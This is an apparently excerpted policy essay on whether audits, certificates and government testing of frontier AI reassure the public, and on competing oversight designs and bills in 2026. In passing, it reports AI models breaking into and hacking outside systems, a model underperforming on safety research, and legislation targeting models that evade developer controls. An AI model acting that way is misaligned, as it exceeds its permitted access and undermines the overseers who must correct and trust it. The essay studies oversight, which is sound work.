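The companies' leaders also talked about trust. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns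 day of accelerating ambition*). Sam Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI wanted to make confident safety cases (arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

There is a reasonable argument behind these remarks. People fear AI partly because they doubt that anyone competent is checking it. The companies and the auditors they hire are competent and can start within months, while a law might take years. People will hear about the checks, believe them and worry less, even if they never read an audit. Most airline passengers have never seen an inspection record, but they board because they assume that somebody qualified has checked the aircraft.

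Brundage and colleagues hope that outside audits will give people "justified confidence", including people who strongly distrust the companies. Hatheway, who wants evaluators with no ties to the industry, argues that large-scale adoption of AI depends on trust, and cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI.

Recent American figures cast doubt on the link between trust and adoption, though. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 US adults in June 2026, found that AI use had risen significantly over the past year while trust in AI stayed low and hardly changed. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 49% used chatbots and 40% expected AI to hurt society. Since people evidently use AI without trusting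 it, the companies may need public confidence less for sales than for politics, because they want towns to accept their data centres. After the meeting, Trump predicted that the data centres would become "very popular".

### What people are afraid of

Polls provide good evidence that Americans want more oversight of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. They also interviewed a science teacher in Utah, who complained that the president was letting the companies "do whatever they want".

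A safety check can't address everything people fear about AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which would become more likely if an audit found that the trucks drove perfectly.

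People also differ about which danger worries them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the accord, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The accord's controls cover some dangers of each kind, such as chemical threats and unintended hacking, but not jobs, electricity bills or the feeling that AI is moving too quickly.

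The level of fear in a poll also depends on the answers offered. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good to society, and 52% chose it. Another 39% said AI did more harm, up from 31% a year earlier. That rise is probably more informative than the level in either poll, and it happened while companies were publishing more safety tests than ever.

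### Who people want to do the testing

Trust in AI is different from trust in the people who check it, and someone may have either without the other. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey that covered both. Only 2% of US adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and another 29% trusted it somewhat. International surveys such as KPMG's mostly concern AI itself, so the evidence about trust in checkers is largely American.

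The Gallup survey also asked who should test AI systems before release. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the survey to 25 April–5 May 2025. A year later, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked whom people trusted to judge whether a model was safe. Two other surveys asked about running or developing AI, which is a related but different question. RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) reported one in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, produced the other.

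| Survey of US adults | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | National sample, spring 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | 1,690 people, 18–19 June 2026 | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
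| Pew, reported by The Next Web | 5,119 people, 2026 | Whether they trust the government to regulate AI, and companies to manage it responsibly | 67% distrust the government, 59% distrust companies |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | National sample, published 30 September 2026 | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 people, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (of increasingly capable AI systems) | "None of the above" was the commonest answer; partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were the most popular real options |
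| Future of Life Institute | Published in 2025 | Who should decide how the most advanced AI develops | International scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific bodies all ranked above AI companies |

The Gallup result is the most encouraging one here for supporters of the accord, because respondents chose independent experts far more often than any other tester, and the accord requires an outside auditor. The percentages add up to 157, so people could choose more than one tester, and at least a fifth must have chosen both independent experts and the government. Many Americans also seem happy for companies to work on safety together. In the same survey, 53% said companies should create a shared set of rules, about as many as wanted the government to write them (54%). Only 16% thought each company should make its own.

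However, people may not count the accord's auditors as independent experts. None of these surveys included a question about whether an expert is still independent when the company chooses them, pays them and decides what they can see. I suspect many people who chose "independent experts" were imagining a university laboratory rather than a consulting firm hired by the company.

Verasight asked people whether they sided with the government or Anthropic, so the question was evidently about a particular dispute over one of Anthropic's models. Of those who took a side, about two in three chose the government. In the same survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

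The RAND survey suggests that industry checks may be least convincing to the people who most want checks. Respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems on a ten-point scale, and 48% gave it a 10. Sargent and colleagues then estimated how this rating related to respondents' choice of who should run such systems, controlling for age, income, sex and views on competition with China. Each extra point lowered the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" by about 9% (coefficient −0.097). Relative to "none of the above", someone who rated monitoring 10 rather than 5 had odds about 38% lower of choosing private firms, 74% higher of choosing the US government, and nearly three times as high of choosing a multinational partnership. These figures may exaggerate distrust of companies as testers, because the question was about running AI systems, which is a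 bigger job than testing them.

Public trust may also depend on which company is making the promise. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2019 that surveys consistently found strong distrust of Facebook, particularly over personal data. Facebook's parent company is now called Meta, and its chief executive helped shape the accord.

### Whether the news gets through

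People can't be reassured by a check they have never heard of. In the Verasight survey, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whom they trusted, although it involved the federal government and one of the best-known AI companies. An auditor's report to a board committee will presumably get less attention, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish it. But 89% of respondents wanted the law to make companies disclose their safety-test results, and the same share wanted mandatory outside reviews of the most powerful systems.

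Those who did hear about the accord may have heard a garbled version. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other", but none of the four layers has one company inspect another. Trump also praised their "self-policing", which understates the outside auditor's role and probably sounds to a suspicious listener like no policing at all. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as automatic regulators, but those agencies mostly act after someone has broken the law.

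Bad news also competes for attention. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People following the news that evening could have learned of both OpenAI's promise to check itself and its executives' reported dismissal of those warnings.

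### Experiments on labels and certificates

Polls record what people say they want, which may differ from what would change their minds. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups. Researchers would tell one group that a company has promised to test its model carefully, another that an independent body has certified the model, and a third that a government agency has tested it as the law requires. The fourth group would hear nothing about checks. Differences in trust between the groups would show the effect of each message.

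Experiments of this kind on frontier models seem to be very rare, though cost is hardly the obstacle. If 24% of people trust a company to begin with, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each of four groups, or 4,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 29% at the usual 5% significance level. Pew's survey was slightly larger than that.

The nearest evidence comes from studies of other AI systems. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Swiss study of certification labels by Scharowski and colleagues, who used interviews and a survey. The labels raised people's trust and their willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. This supports the reassurance argument, but the participants were judging imagined scenarios with the label in front of them. The study doesn't show whether they would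 have noticed a label in ordinary life, or still believed it after reading about a break-in.

The review also describes contrary evidence from interviews that Lassiter and Fleischmann conducted with American AI auditors in 2024. Auditors use many different methods and know much more than users do, which can reduce users' trust in AI systems. If one auditor passes a model after reading documents and another fails it after attacking it for a month, a customer may reasonably conclude that audits reveal little. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) similarly warns that consumers may not believe that a system with a trust mark behaves more responsibly than one without.

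*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits add to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has real consequences. By that standard, the accord is weak on both counts, since most people have never heard of the auditors and it specifies no penalty for failing.

Comparisons between countries provide little evidence about whether regulation raises trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos surveys from 30 countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, both of which came under the EU's AI Act during those years, but by only 5 in Britain, which didn't. It is hard to attribute the difference to the law because ChatGPT also became popular over the same period, few people know what the act contains, and many of its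 rules had yet to take effect.

### Why an official pass may not reassure people either

In the Pew survey, more people distrusted the government to regulate AI (67%) than distrusted companies to manage it (59%). If every respondent was asked both questions, at least 26% distrusted both. Replacing a company's check with a government one would not reassure these people.

People can distrust the government because they doubt its competence or because they doubt its honesty, and the two call for different remedies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI regulation, measured trust in government mainly by asking whether it was competent to manage and regulate AI, and acknowledges that this may not capture trust directly. Hiring more specialists at a testing agency might reassure someone who thinks officials are honest but lack expertise, but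 it would not reassure someone who thinks the White House would hide a bad result.

The second worry is hard to dismiss while the American testing centre publishes nothing and its staff report informally to the White House. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Trust in the federal government also tends to rise among supporters of the party that wins the presidency and fall among supporters of the other party. An official pass might therefore reassure one half of the country one year and the other half four years later, even if the quality of the tests stayed the same.

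Even so, people want the government to have the power to act. In the Verasight survey, 80% would let it block a system found to pose a risk. When officials and companies disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say and 16% the companies, with the rest unsure. This needn't contradict the Pew result, since people can doubt the government's competence and still not want companies to judge their own safety.

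The administration's approach fits poorly with these preferences. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

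### Customers, insurers and investors

The public is only one audience for a check, and probably the one least able to use it. A bank considering whether to let an AI agent handle its accounts can employ someone to read the audit. Desai thinks business buyers need to know who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. If the audit didn't cover the feature the bank wants, the bank can ask for another test or choose a different supplier.

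Products for these buyers already exist. Desai describes a joint offering from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, a long-established examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with a certificate for AI agents that involves technical tests every three months. Buyers can use it to compare suppliers of products such as customer-service agents. It wouldn't show the public whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and buyers have little commercial reason to ask.

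Buyers can also be fooled by careless audits. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If customers see only that a supplier has "passed an audit", a cheap, shallow audit is worth as much to the supplier as a thorough one, and thorough auditors lose business.

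Insurers have a stronger reason to read closely, because they pay if they are wrong. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover for such risks when buying from frontier developers. The public could also learn something from insurers' decisions that an audit summary doesn't provide, since people can understand what it means when no insurer will cover a model without understanding the model itself. Still, an insurer normally limits how much it will pay, so it has less reason to worry about a catastrophe's losses above that limit.

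*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) says that investors can use audits to verify a company's claims during due diligence, the investigation before a large purchase. Investors sometimes get franker information than the public does. Basu reports that in the same week Anthropic signed an accord meant to build confidence, its leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that hides a serious risk from investors can expect to be sued. But investors mainly want to know what a disaster would cost the company, rather than how it would harm everyone else.

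Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. There are good security reasons for this, but it means the people the accord most wants to reassure get the least information.

### When reassurance misleads

A check that calms people without making a model safer can also change what they do. If an audit confirms only that a company followed its own weak standards, a hospital may still become more willing to use the model and a legislator less inclined to propose a law. Fear of AI helped bring about the accord, so if the accord removes that fear without reducing the danger, it also removes much of the pressure for something better.

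The signatories and their allies already disagree about how much the accord has achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. A reassured public would make it easier for Sacks's view to prevail, whether or not it was right.

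Groundless fear also does harm. Someone who avoids a reliable medical tool because of stories about rogue agents may get worse care. The remedy is good evidence about that tool. A general assurance that the industry is policing itself would also reassure people about unreliable tools.

Better checks may at first make people more worried. Suppose again that an invented company finds 80 of the 100 dangerous models among a thousand and discloses half of what it finds. The public hears about 40 dangerous models. If the company starts disclosing 90% of its findings, the public hears about 72, although the models are no more dangerous than before. People who judge the company by that number would lose confidence in it, even though the chance that a model it reports as clean is dangerous would have fallen from 6.3% to 3.0%.

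Judging a check by how people feel about it creates a serious problem. By that measure, OpenAI would have done better not to report that its own model did worse work on safety research. A record of bad findings also makes a later good one believable, since a checker that has never failed anybody may be unable or unwilling to. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early proposal for outside audits, suggested publishing auditors' results partly to increase confidence in the auditing itself.

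Disclosing safety failures may hurt the companies' reputations less than they fear. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good. The answers hardly changed, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by their models between the two polls. People may give companies some credit for admitting the break-ins, or their opinion may already have been so low that more hacked servers made no difference.

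## Ways of dividing the work between companies, auditors and the state

Most detailed proposals for overseeing frontier AI use more than one kind of evaluator. Companies will keep testing their own models whatever the law requires, because they need the results to train the next ones. A public agency needs the company's help to test a model well, and an outside auditor needs someone with the power to act on its findings.

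A government can divide the work by risk, with one checker assessing biological weapons risks and another assessing data protection. It can also divide a single evaluation by stage, with one group writing the test and others running it and interpreting the results.

### What nine other industries do

Stein and colleagues, who made the earlier staffing estimate, also offer a principle for dividing the work. They compared aircraft certification; the approval of medical software and radio devices; cybersecurity audits of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors; and audits of annual reports, financial securities and large online platforms. All the cases are American except the platform audits, which are European.

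The researchers scored each industry on seven factors. They group four of these under "criticality": how uncertain the risks are, how much outsiders could be harmed, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the auditor's information would be. The other three are how few companies dominate the market, how rare the necessary skills are, and how much attention the public pays.

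The measurements are rough. The researchers measured public attention by counting news search results and rare skills by looking at salaries. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. The nuclear industry scored 1,500, which they classed as high. A market split equally among six companies would score about 1,670.

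Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries that were highly critical and concentrated. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials and plant staff collect the evidence together, and the officials judge it. Private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices and annual reports. There are far too many radio devices for officials to test each one, and a faulty one does limited harm.

Stein and colleagues describe the choice between public and private auditors as a trade-off, because public bodies are usually more independent while private auditors are usually more efficient. They suggest that policymakers first assess how critical an audit is. A public body, or somebody it appoints, should carry out critical audits. Policymakers would then consider who has the skills, access and capacity for the number of audits needed, and choose the auditor that best fits both requirements.

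The study describes what governments do, which may differ from what works. The researchers assumed, without testing, that a system works well when its auditors suit its industry.

For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks, especially tests that require secret information or a full (white-box) or partial (grey-box) view of the model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could do most governance and security audits, which other industries have largely standardised, and many black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The public body would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

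A private auditor need not be chosen by the company it audits. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Neither is true of most frontier AI testing yet, so on a strict reading of their position, a public body should appoint even private auditors. Under the White House accord, however, the companies appoint them.

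The best division of work may also change over time. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, regulators had continued access to companies' information and used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. The accord reverses this order. Private auditors start before common standards exist, and laws may follow. This is quicker, but officials who have never seen the inside of an AI company will find it hard to write good standards.

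### Who should write the test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements for an earlier stage, writing the test. A public agency can write the test itself, write it with outside experts under contract, pay others to write it independently, or leave it to the AI company.

They announce nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements but number only eight. Four concern the risk:

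- whether the test's author knows the subject, such as virology;
- whether the author may see any secret information the test requires;
- how urgently somebody needs the test;
- how strong the author's reasons are for wanting to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires;
- how much it costs to develop;
- whether the author has the technical skill it demands;
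- how easily somebody else could verify that the finished test works.

The agency first rules out anyone who lacks the skill, clearance, access or money to write the test. It then chooses the most suitable of the remaining candidates, considering who would produce a good test fastest and who is independent enough, given how bad the harm would be. A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be suitable if a public body could detect a faulty test. I think this exception is the most useful idea in the memo because it lets companies use their expertise wherever somebody else can check the result.

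The table applies the sorting to three jobs. The first two columns mostly follow examples from Thurnherr and colleagues. Their memo covers only tests of models, so the last column extends their criteria to a security audit, and its answer comes from Stein and colleagues.

| | Detailed help with an advanced biological weapon | Resistance to cyber misuse through ordinary access | A company's internal security practices |
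|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Rare; government weapons experts have some of them | Available inside and outside government | An established profession |
| Secret information | Probably classified | Mostly none | The company's secrets, and sometimes intelligence about attackers |
| Access | The model's inner workings | What a customer has | Networks, buildings, records and staff |
| Who could do it | A public agency | Agencies, companies and outside testers | Security firms and agencies |
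| Who should do it | The agency, in-house | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps companies too if others can verify their tests | An accredited private auditor under public oversight |

Who should test a model for biological weapons risk depends on what the test measures. If an agency wants to know whether a model helps a beginner use knowledge that is already public, nothing in the test is classified, and a trial comparing people with and without the model needs biologists and volunteers more than special access. Because a model could help in many ways and few people are good at writing such tests, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups to write them, and might also require companies to write some. A law that gave all "biological risk" testing to a public agency would waste the agency's scarce staff on work that others could do.

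Having several groups test a model is an advantage in itself when the risk is cyber misuse by people with ordinary access. Nobody knows all the ways an attacker might approach a model, so five groups with different ideas will probably find more of them than a single group with five times the budget.

A company has more reason to be careful about its own security than about misuse by customers, because the theft of a model's weights would hurt its business. The chemical companies that cut accidents but not pollution were responding to a similar difference in incentives. But a stolen model can also harm people outside the company, and the thieves may work for a foreign government. In that case, an ordinary security auditor would need the intelligence services to explain how the thieves operate.

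The criteria can also conflict. If a new danger is urgent and only the developer has the necessary access, the developer is the fastest choice but also the least independent. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case. A more serious gap is that none of the eight criteria covers whether the public will learn the result. In the United States, applying them would assign the most dangerous biological tests to an agency that has stopped publishing. That agency might still be the right choice, but a law would have to require it to report at least whether a model passed.

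### Four designs

When it is clear who is suited to a job, somebody still has to set the standard, pay for the work and act on the result. The four main designs differ in who does each of these.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who may block a release | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded standards body | The body, under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the companies | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass before its release in the US | The companies that pay for the tests soften them |
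| Licensed private evaluators | The government, which also licenses the evaluators | A licensed evaluator, often one the developer picks | Usually the developer | The government, if the law allows it | Developers shop for a lenient evaluator |
| Independent clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | An accredited auditor that the clearinghouse assigns | Companies that opt in, through fees | Nobody, unless another law adds the power | Careless companies stay out, or there are too few auditors to assign |
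| Direct public testing | A public agency | The agency or experts it appoints | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The agency | Too little skill, too much delay, or political misuse |

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for an **industry-funded standards body** in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model.

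Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body that would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them would become a condition of release in the United States. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, then learn to write its own, which it would keep secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

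This design deals well with the shortage of money and skills. Hassabis wants industry funding so that the body can pay for world-class staff and large-scale computing, which the Commerce Department's testing centre can't afford on its present budget. The proposal also resembles INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, more than the accord does, because a federal agency would back it.

But FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can displease any one of them with little risk. If membership of the new body were voluntary and five AI developers funded it equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw 20% of its budget. Compulsory fees would reduce this problem, but it would still be difficult to find board members who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies.

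Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough. This could be very valuable, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. But antitrust law normally forbids such agreements between competitors, so the government would probably have to authorise a slowdown. Hassabis would have the body test foreign models that anyone can download, but it could do little about one that failed, because it couldn't recall the copies of the weights people already had.

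Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the watchdog would be running before the end of 2026 and thought the other leading developers agreed "at a high level". The accord they signed in September does not create such a body.

**Licensed private evaluators.** Freedman and Hadfield favour a design in which the government licenses private evaluators and developers must use one. Evaluators then have a valuable licence to lose. Private firms can also hire quickly and compete to develop better tests, while officials concentrate on checking the evaluators.

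The danger of letting developers choose their own evaluators is that they can shop around for a lenient one. Suppose there are five licensed evaluators, each with an 80% chance of failing a certain dangerous model. If somebody else assigns the evaluator, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly try all five and publish the best result, the chance that at least one passes the model is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵, if their judgements are independent), even though every evaluator is fairly good and nobody has been dishonest. A real developer couldn't easily commission five full audits in secret, but a few conversations might be enough to learn which evaluator is the most lenient.

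Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they approach would help, as would publishing each evaluator's record. Licensing evaluators would not help on its own, since the Gujarat auditors who misreported pollution were licensed.

**An independent clearinghouse.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which appeared the day before the accord, goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor would have no reason to please a developer, because the developer could neither hire it nor refuse to pay it.

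In their memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They think two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will seriously weaken agencies' neutral technical oversight. This worry is reasonable, but a federal clearinghouse under direct government oversight could come under the same political pressure, since a president who couldn't change an audit might still influence who gets accredited.

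The opt-in fee is another weakness, because the careless companies that the public most needs examined have a strong incentive not to join. Careful companies gain from joining, since a credible audit distinguishes them from careless ones. Customers or insurers might insist on membership, but a law would be more reliable.

A simpler fund could solve part of the problem without assigning assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund managed by a separate organisation, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. To qualify, assessors would need a record of red teaming and strong security of their own. According to the article, money isn't enough without professional rules and other structural checks, such as a second reviewer for each piece of work.

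**Direct public testing with the power to block.** According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration for AI, with the power to block a model from its first day. The European Commission already has a version of this power but can use it only after a model's release.

Only this design lets the body that finds a danger act on it without asking anyone else. That saves time but concentrates a lot of power. In one federal court's view, the American government has already retaliated against Anthropic over a dispute about military uses. An official who can block a model could do the same in the name of safety. Even an honest agency may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost when a medical tool arrives six months late.

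These designs can be combined. An agency with the power to block could get most of its evidence from clearinghouse auditors and run only the classified tests itself. That would follow Stein and colleagues' principle fairly closely.

### The proposals in Washington

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans eight days apart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's proposed evaluator couldn't block a release, while under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's system needs to work doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

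Anthropic's plan combines licensed evaluators with government power. Under its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that this evaluator would have no financial ties to the company, and that a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable evaluator. A federal law would override state laws only if it was at least as strict.

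The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress looks considerably weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details Politico published on 16 October.

| | Anthropic's plan, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | A qualified evaluator, under a rating and assignment system | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department; they need no licence |
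| Who pays them | Not the developer | The developer may, if payment doesn't depend on the results |
| When the government may block a model | When the model fails its tests | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strict | Some overridden |

In the draft, the risk also has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that finds such a risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department can't block the model by itself. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to block it.

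The word "imminent" makes the fifty-casualty threshold much harder to meet. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping somebody kill 10,000 people within three years. The expected number of deaths is 200, four times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that such a risk is not imminent. Most evidence from evaluations is of this kind, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but rarely that a particular person is about to use it.

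The argument for going to court is that it protects developers from a hostile or careless government, and Anthropic has good reason to want that protection. Judges also have to give reasons, and their rulings are usually public. However, a court could provide the same protection by quickly reviewing an agency's order after it had paused the release, which would keep the model off the market during the review.

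Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and could forestall stronger laws later. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the June proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the differences in the table. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill after the backlash. The company admitted that some wording in the part about state laws was "not precise enough".

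In November, Amodei (2026) published a new outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that is closer to the June plan and in some ways goes beyond it. It lists five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

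Every design based on testing before release misses models that are never meant for release, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The power over training fills that gap. An agency that could stop training would need to know what was happening inside the company during training, which is presumably why the outline also includes embedded evaluators. But the outline is not yet a bill, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

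The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. They took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its main requirements are model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is therefore closest to private evaluation under public rules. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

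Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks its oversight begins too late, because it lacks truly independent verification and a requirement to keep records as events happen. The summer's break-ins support the point about records, since Anthropic found its own three only because it still had logs from months earlier. An auditor can't do much if a company has already deleted its logs.

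The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their tests. Anthropic says its own plan would add regular independent evaluation to those laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

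A stricter California bill, the Assure Act, appeared in December 2026. It would place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited evaluators inside voluntarily, but a law could stop a company from sending them away after a bad report.

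The bill is new and may change or fail. California would also need officials who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm within hours, and it would have to compete with other employers for the few people qualified to do this.

States could reward outside audits instead of requiring them, for example by giving audited developers some protection in lawsuits. Companies would then want the cheapest audit that earned the protection. If the audit was poor, victims would lose part of their right to sue and get little safety in return. Such a reward therefore makes sense only where someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

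All of this depends on what Congress does about state laws. The FRONTIER Act is meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, and companies would have a fair complaint if fifty states each sent their own auditors. But if a weak federal law overrides a strong state one, developers will face less scrutiny than if Congress had done nothing. Anthropic's June condition would avoid this by letting a federal law replace only state laws that are no stricter than it is.

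### The charge of regulatory capture

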